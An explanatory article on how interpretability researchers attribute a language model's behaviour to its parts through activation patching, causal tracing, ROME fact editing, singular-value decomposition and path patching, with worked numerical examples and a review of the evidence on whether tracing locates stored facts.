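# Causal interventions and singular-value decomposition as ways to attribute a neural network's behaviour to its parts

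## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to part of a network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it automatically, so its builders usually cannot say which numbers produce a particular behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as working out the function of a network's different parts. Attribution is a narrower task within the field, in which a researcher takes one behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and identifies the parts responsible for it.

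Researchers can attribute a behaviour to part of a network through causal interventions, in which they change a value inside the network while it runs and measure what happens to the output. They can also use singular-value decomposition (SVD), a linear algebra method that breaks a matrix of trained weights into simpler pieces they can inspect without running the network.

### The parts of a transformer

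Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

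Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this picture the usual starting point for interpretability work. In their account the residual stream does no processing itself. It is a sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

The picture leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the network applies before each component reads the stream.

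Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes how strongly to attend to each position j up to and including i, then writes a weighted mixture of what it finds there:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The matrix W_OV, the product W_O W_V of the head's output and value matrices, determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Where it attends depends on W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the product of its query and key matrices. The head scores each pair of positions as xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ and applies softmax to the scores. Both products are large square matrices, but their rank is at most the dimension of the head, often 64 or 128. Some papers write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the product. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based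 Language Models* (2024), for example, writes the OV matrix as W_V W_O.

A multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with the neuron's input direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output direction, scaled by the result, to the stream. Because the nonlinear function comes between the layer's two matrices, they can't be multiplied into one, unlike W_O and W_V.

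An activation is a value that the network computes while processing a particular input. A parameter, or weight, is a number that training sets and the network then uses on every input. The residual stream, a neuron's output and a head's attention pattern are activations, while W_OV, W_QK and the MLP matrices consist of parameters. The attention pattern counts as an activation because it changes with every prompt, although it can look like a property of the head. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares parameters to a computer program's instructions and activations to its memory. He adds that understanding a parameter requires understanding the activations it connects.

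Activations are hard to read partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents as directions) than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but they interfere, because a component that reads along one direction also picks up minus one half of any other feature present. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and single heads also often respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. The parts named in the architecture may therefore be the wrong units for an explanation.

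Researchers nevertheless have to start with some choice of parts. In a computational graph, each component is a node, and an edge connects two components wherever the output of one enters the input of the other. Since transformer components all read from the same running sum, each has an edge to every later component. A circuit is a set of these components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) calls it "the path" through the graph that lets the model solve a task, which suggests that there is only one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more modest standard, in which researchers typically test whether a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

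### Three questions that look like one

Attributing a behaviour to part of a network could mean finding which activations, at which layers and positions, hold the information the output depends on. It could also mean finding which connections carry that information between components, or which parameters, the numbers learned in training, turn it into an answer.

A hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates the difference between a behaviour's information, connections and parameters. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Once the head has written to it, the residual stream at "Peace" contains the information about both words. The connections run from "Nobel" to the head,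 from the head and "Peace" to the neuron, and from the neuron to the output. The parameters include the head's OV and QK matrices and the neuron's input and output weights.

An experimenter who learns only that the residual stream at "Peace" holds both words does not know which head put "Nobel" there or which neuron uses it. The residual stream has no parameters of its own, so replacing one residual-stream vector can restore the entire behaviour without showing which parameters are responsible for it.

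The same gap exists for heads and neurons, which do have parameters. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the parameters that create those signals lie elsewhere. They studied instruction following by moving parameters from a specialised model into the base model it came from. Early components were the likely sources, and attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed their signals. This evidence covers only one behaviour, and "source" here means the source of a difference between two models, which is narrower than the origin of the whole capability.

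Starting from the parameters has the opposite weakness. A head's OV matrix may be well suited to copying names, yet contribute nothing on a prompt where the head attends to other tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. These measure how strongly the later layer would read what the earlier one writes. The connection is available on every input, but the virtual weights don't show whether the network uses it on a given prompt.

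### Changing an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" (the clean run) and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted run), overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, and measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Repeating this for each layer, position and component shows where in the network the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

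The map covers only the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would pick out the places that represent the language of the sentence. It could miss the parts that recall facts, since the network may use them in the same way for both prompts.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) place such experiments within the general theory of causation. They treat the computational graph as a causal graph and call any node between input and output a mediator. A mediator's indirect effect is the value of some output measure when the mediator takes its natural value, minus its value when an experimenter sets the mediator to another value.

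Patching can run in either direction. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting a value in a clean run tests whether the activation is necessary to keep it. Papers often call the two "denoising" and "noising", and it is tempting to treat them as mirror images. Heimersheim and Nanda show why they are not:

- If component C needs clean signals from both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B remains corrupted. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.
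- If C needs a clean signal from only one of them, corrupting A alone achieves nothing, because B covers for it. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

The Nobel circuit is of the first kind. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because the neuron still receives a corrupted "Peace". Anyone who ran only the restoring experiment would credit the neuron alone. The neuron's restored value already reflects clean versions of everything upstream, so tests of sufficiency can favour later parts of a network. Tests of necessity can understate a head's importance, because some networks contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

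Ablation is a blunter intervention that aims to remove what an activation contributes. Versions of ablation differ in what they replace the activation with. For example, a neuron might output 2, 3, 4 and 11 on the four inputs of a tiny dataset, and the model might be processing the input that gives 11.

| Type of ablation | What replaces the activation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 |
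| Mean | Its average over the dataset | 5 |
| Noise | Its own value plus a random number | 11 plus a random draw |
| Resampling | Its value on another input from the dataset | 2, 3 or 4 |

This neuron never produces 0 or 5, so later components may misbehave because they received an unfamiliar value, not because they lost information they needed. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes the same warning about zero ablation. Researchers often prefer resampling because it at least replaces each activation with a value that real inputs produce. Another option is to add noise to the token embeddings at the start of the network, as causal tracing does to create its corrupted run.

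### Measuring the change

A patch usually shifts the output only partway, so the measured effect depends on the metric. One common metric, the logit difference, is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is logit(Mary) − logit(John). A component that favours names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. Logits are also a steadier scale than probabilities. With two candidate answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the correct one from 50 to 88 per cent if the difference began at zero, but only from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent if it began at five.

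*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit difference, and when measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. They also warn that a patch that simply damages the model can look like a recovery, because a corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately shows whether this has happened.

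Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities. If P is the original distribution and Q the one after the intervention, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over every token t. It equals zero only when the two distributions agree completely. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an intervention makes them equal, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). KL divergence counts a change in any direction as a departure, including one that improves the answer. That is useful when a network contains heads that work against the correct answer, because leaving those heads out of a circuit can push its logit difference above the full model's. The drawback is that KL divergence also registers changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

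Share of loss recovered puts a result on a scale between a broken model and the intact one. Loss is the quantity that training reduces; for a language model it is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Then

share recovered = (baseline loss − loss under the intervention) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the baseline is the loss after some thorough corruption. With an original loss of 2, a baseline of 6 and a loss of 2.4 under the intervention, the share is 3.6/4, or 90 per cent. A harsher baseline of 10 would turn the same experiment into 95 per cent, so the figure means little without its baseline. The size of the circuit matters as well. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80 per cent of performance from 1 per cent of the components more impressive than 90 per cent from 10 per cent of them.

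Researchers use all these measures to judge faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. A circuit can have the same logit difference as the full model and still have a large KL divergence from it, so researchers who call a circuit faithful need to say which measure they used.

### Splitting a weight matrix

The singular-value decomposition starts from a matrix and needs no input text. It writes any matrix W as a sum:

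W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its output always lies along a single direction. The unit vectors vᵢ and uᵢ are the term's input and output directions. Its strength sᵢ, or singular value, is positive, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

Take the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). To find its input directions, multiply the transpose of W by W, which gives the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). That matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 8 and (1, −1) by a factor of 2. The singular values of W are the square roots of these factors, 2√2 and √2. Scaling the two directions to length one gives v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Applying W to each and dividing by its singular value gives the output directions, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0,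 1). So W is the sum of two terms:

- the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), of strength 2√2;
- the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), of strength √2.

The stronger term adds the two input numbers, doubles the sum and writes the result to the first output. The weaker term subtracts the second number from the first and writes the difference to the second output. For the input (3, 1), they produce (8, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to W's output, (8, 2).

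*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an online tutorial, compares the terms to MLP neurons, since each term detects one direction and writes another, though without the nonlinear step. The tutorial also sets out the Eckart–Young theorem, which explains why the ranking is useful. Keeping only the strongest k terms gives the rank-k matrix whose entries are closest to those of W. However, a large singular value need not matter to behaviour if the network rarely sends anything along that term's input direction. In the example, the stronger term produces nothing on the input (1, −1).

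### Gradients

The gradient of a loss, or of an output measure such as a logit difference, with respect to a weight matrix W has the same shape as W. Each entry is the rate at which the loss or measure changes as the corresponding entry of W changes, with the input and all other parameters held fixed.

Suppose the example matrix W receives the input (3, 1), and the measure is its first output minus its second, which is 8 − 2 = 6. The gradient of the measure with respect to W has rows (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Raising the top-left entry of W from 2 to 2.1 should therefore add 0.3 to the measure, and it does. The prediction would hold for a change of any size here, because nothing nonlinear follows the matrix, but in a full network it is reliable only for small changes. Sun and colleagues accept that limit when they multiply gradients by the differences between two models' parameters. This lets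 them quickly estimate the effect of swapping each neuron's parameters when carrying out every swap would take too much computation.

Unlike W, a gradient changes with the input. If the input changes from (3, 1) to (1, −1), the gradient's rows become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while W and its singular values stay the same. A gradient is also a matrix, so a researcher can apply the same decomposition to it and obtain directions that reflect both the parameters and the inputs.

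## How does causal tracing locate a behaviour?

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for finding where a language model recalls facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. A prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. The researchers used tracing to choose a layer and then rewrote facts by changing that layer's weights, so their work also tests whether an experiment on activations can locate parameters.

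### Three runs of one prompt

Tracing the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every hidden state (the residual stream at one position after one layer) and records the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the other words alone. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
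3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its saved clean value.

Two differences summarise the result, where o is the correct object:

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced a nearly identical prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a hidden state raised the probability to 0.6, that state's indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65 per cent of the total effect.

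Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid of indirect effects. The corner for the last position and final layer is uninformative because the model computes its prediction from that hidden state, so restoring it always recovers the whole answer.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes correctly. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and repeated each trace with ten noise samples. The noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0 per cent to about 8.5, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

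Large indirect effects appeared at two sites. One was in the upper layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other, which was a new finding, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the model answers.

Meng and colleagues separated the effect of the MLP layers from that of attention by restoring only what the MLP layers, or only what attention, added to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

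| Restored activation | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, at layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last prompt token | About 8 |

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site depends on the MLP layers that follow it. They restored a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The early hidden states therefore seem to matter because later MLP layers process them.

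Based on these results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

The pattern is an average, and some facts depart from it. When the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and when it names the city where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, its answer does not depend on "Electric". The pattern was more consistent across models than across facts. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, though attention in their first layers had a larger effect at the subject's last token.

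### Noise or a different subject

Meng and colleagues tried other noise distributions and also corrupted the token after the subject, with similar results, but all of these tests relied on noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

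One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak was hard to see, and it was two to five times lower across different numbers of restored layers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, like zero ablation, also makes later components malfunction by feeding them unfamiliar values. Their evidence comes from a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk. A few attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and on clean prompts they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads gave the two names similar shares of their attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct this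 attention recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

This evidence is tentative, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Noise also hides most of the information the model could use about the subject, whereas replacing the subject with the Colosseum preserves the information that it is a famous European landmark. A trace based on replacement can therefore miss the places where the model computes that information. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

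The choice of metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When a trace uses noise and measures logit difference, the subject's middle tokens have a larger effect than its last one, which weakens the case that the end of the subject has a special role. Measuring probability can also cause a trace to miss components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3 per cent, such a component can lower it by three points at most.

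Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look sharper. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, the peak was weak. Restoring them jointly gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may carry out a computation together that none can do alone, or a restored block may keep corrupted signals from re-entering between its layers. In either case, the MLP effect of 6.6 points in GPT-2 XL belongs to a block covering about a fifth of the network and should not be assigned to layer 17 alone.

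### Editing a fact with ROME

Tracing had pointed to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and Meng and colleagues wanted to know whether the weights that produce those outputs store the fact. They treated W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the activations of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream there.

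Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value that belongs to one key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after various short random texts, and average the neuron activations at its last token. This gives the key k.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP output at that token. A KL-divergence penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle does not turn into something else.
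3. Change the matrix so that it maps k to v.

The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Including C makes the edit disturb the layer's existing key-value pairs as little as possible. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

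The earlier example matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), shows the effect when C is the identity matrix. It maps the key (3, 1) to (8, 2). Suppose the new value should be (8, 12). Then Λ = (0, 10)/10 = (0, 1), and the edit adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). The new matrix has rows (2, 2) and (4, 0), and it maps (3, 1) to (8, 12). The key (1, −3), which is at right angles to the edited key, still maps to (−4, 4). The key (1, 0) overlaps with the edited key, and its value changes from (2, 1) to (2, 4). An edit to one subject can therefore change the values of other subjects with similar keys.

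Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, to measure such spillover. On 7,500 of these statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the false object to the true one almost every time, and 96.4 per cent of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the original object, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the false statements just as reliably, but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

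Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and those around layer 18, close to the early site, carried over best to rewordings. They took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

The agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then an edit should work better at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact than at one with a small effect.

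They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers, restoring five at a time. Each layer's tracing effect was the largest share of the lost probability that it recovered at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the false object before and after the edit. A score of 1 means the edit raised the probability as far as possible.

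At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions, in which the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those figures alone would be weak evidence. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. However, they repeated the comparison with four other editing goals, some of which left much more variation unexplained. The table gives the results for ROME.

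| Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false object | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Produce the answer the model gave under noise | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Make the true object unlikely | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Make the true object more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Produce the true object despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 42.5% |

Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods. The largest gain from adding tracing, 3.2 percentage points, came from fine-tuning five layers to produce the true object despite noise, the goal most like causal tracing. Tracing was just as uninformative for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

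### Storage and override

This result can be read to mean that causal tracing doesn't find where a model stores a fact. As in the Nobel example, a large effect shows only that the information has arrived at that point in the network, which may be some way downstream of the weights that supplied it.

Some evidence for this reading doesn't depend on editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, reports that rewording a prompt can change the traced layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the traced layer was 16 with "is in the middle of", 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, it moved from layer 18 to layer 14. The weights are the same whatever the wording, so a trace that moves this much can't directly show where they store the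 fact. These are only a few examples, though, and a model could conceivably store the same fact in several places and use different ones for different wordings.

Hase and colleagues lean towards the other reading, that a successful edit is a poor test of location. In their view, tracing measures where the network carries information about a fact, while editing measures where an intervention can change the output, and these places may differ. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit at one layer could override what other layers contribute. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers.

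Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give the best experimental support for this second reading. They studied how truthfully Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, answers questions that people often get wrong. An earlier method had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and steered the model by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Steering these heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

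Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits they trained to be as effective as possible. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training edits across all the heads, but editing random sets often did too. They then sampled 24 single heads and found five that were each as effective alone. None of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads had seemed better because the earlier edits were weak.

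Their experiment concerns truthfulness and attention heads, so it doesn't directly test facts in MLP layers. If the result carries over to those facts, the missing correlation is little evidence against causal tracing, because edits can succeed in places that have no special connection to the behaviour. But ROME's success is then little evidence for tracing either, and Meng and colleagues had relied on it as confirmation. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that MLP layers matter at the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. That claim is about a region shared by many facts, and the evidence does not support using a single trace to identify the layer whose parameters store a particular fact.

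### Choosing layers in 2026

Recent work on knowledge editing mostly fits this distinction between a shared region and an individual fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the best layer to edit is the same for a majority of facts, even when their content differs. That would explain why the choice of layer strongly affected Hase and colleagues' results, while differences between the traces of individual facts had little effect. The paper also reports that existing selection methods miss the best layer, and proposes estimating each layer's influence from gradients instead.

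Many researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, usually after averaging over facts. They often then edit those layers with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several MLP layers. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and, in each, edits the seven consecutive layers with the largest total indirect effect. In Llama-3.1-8B these are layers 2 to 8. For Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) selects layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLP outputs and freezing the attention outputs differ most. It bases this choice on both tracing and a comparison of edits across eight candidate ranges of layers.

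Tracing can also show that different forms of the same rule depend on different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules expressed as a formula, a description or a worked instance. Formulas and descriptions had their largest effects in earlier layers and instances in middle layers, so the paper's editing method changes a different group of layers for instances than for the other two forms.

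Direct comparisons suggest that average traces offer some guidance on which layers to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Traced layers did slightly better than the last three layers on most measures. On the generalisation test where the methods differed most, traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9. Traced layers did worse on one test of whether unrelated knowledge survived, scoring 17.4 against 19.8. The last three layers are an easy baseline to beat, because tracing and editing studies both favour earlier layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the first generalisation score to 76.3 but lowered the score on another generalisation test.

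Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words throughout a text instead of predicting one word after another. They paired two of these models with conventional models of the same size and depth. In all four, tracing located the familiar site, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, though its peak was weaker in the diffusion models. The best layers for editing overlapped with that site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit in each model by trying edits and measuring the results.

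## How does path patching find the connections in a circuit?

Causal tracing restores an activation for every later component at once, so it can't show which of those components used it. Path patching changes what one component sends along chosen connections and leaves its other connections alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, chooses between two names in a sentence.

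### Patching one connection

Consider a network in which a = x, b = 2a and the output is a + b. The clean input x = 1 gives an output of 3, and the corrupted input x = 0 gives 0. In a corrupted run, an experimenter can restore a to its clean value of 1 in three ways:

| Where a takes its clean value | Value of b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Only on the direct connection to the output | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
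| Only on the connection to b | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Ordinary activation patching gives only the total of 3. Path patching splits it into a direct effect of 1 and an effect of 2 through b.

These effects add up because every step in the network is linear. If the output were a × b, restoring either connection alone would give 0, but restoring both would give 2. If the output were the larger of a and b, the separate effects would be 1 and 2, but the joint effect would be only 2. Transformers contain nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the functions inside MLP layers, so the effects of separate paths may not add up to the effect of patching them together, and reading them as shares of a total is risky.

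To patch a connection in a transformer, the experimenter chooses an original prompt, a new prompt, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is an attention head. A receiver can be the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and cache the output of every head.
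2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its cached value from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its cached value from the original prompt, and recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation.
3. During this run, record the value that each receiver would take given the changed sender.
4. Run the original prompt one last time with the receivers set to the recorded values. Recompute everything that follows them and measure the change in logit difference.

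Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through MLPs. In step 4 the later heads are recomputed to measure how the receiver's new value affects the answer. Wang and colleagues used a clean original prompt and a corrupted new one, so a large fall in the logit difference meant that the model's answer depended on the connection.

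### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. In the example above, a + b becomes x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ feeds the direct path and x₂ feeds the path through b. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, the experimenter feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others, then calculates:

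proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

The unexplained effect is the distance between the original output and the output of this test. The total effect is the distance from the original output when every path receives the different input. If someone claims that only the path through b matters, the test gives 2 instead of the original 3. The unexplained effect is 1 and the total effect is 3, so the claim explains 67 per cent of the total effect.

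Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to refine an account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, an induction head helps the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, a previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that token.

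This account was right about the connections it named, but in a two-layer model without MLP layers it explained only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the loss. The score rose to 48.6 per cent when the researchers added paths through other first-layer heads, and to 55.2 per cent when they also allowed for matches several tokens long. Looking at the tokens the hypothesis predicted badly, they noticed that one induction head also tends to repeat earlier tokens whether or not they fit the pattern. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

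A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but other paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing most of these components explains the output perfectly, even though the others also contribute to the vote. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which can also test claims about what the components represent.

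### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification, which uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", and not the subject, "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task, but it may use a stricter standard than whether the correct name has a higher logit than one other name.

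For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted version with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They then worked backwards from the output, patching the connection from each head at the last token to the logits. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.)

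The three helpful heads attended mostly to "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Path patching had found these heads but hadn't shown that they copy names in general, so the researchers tested this using the heads' weights. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

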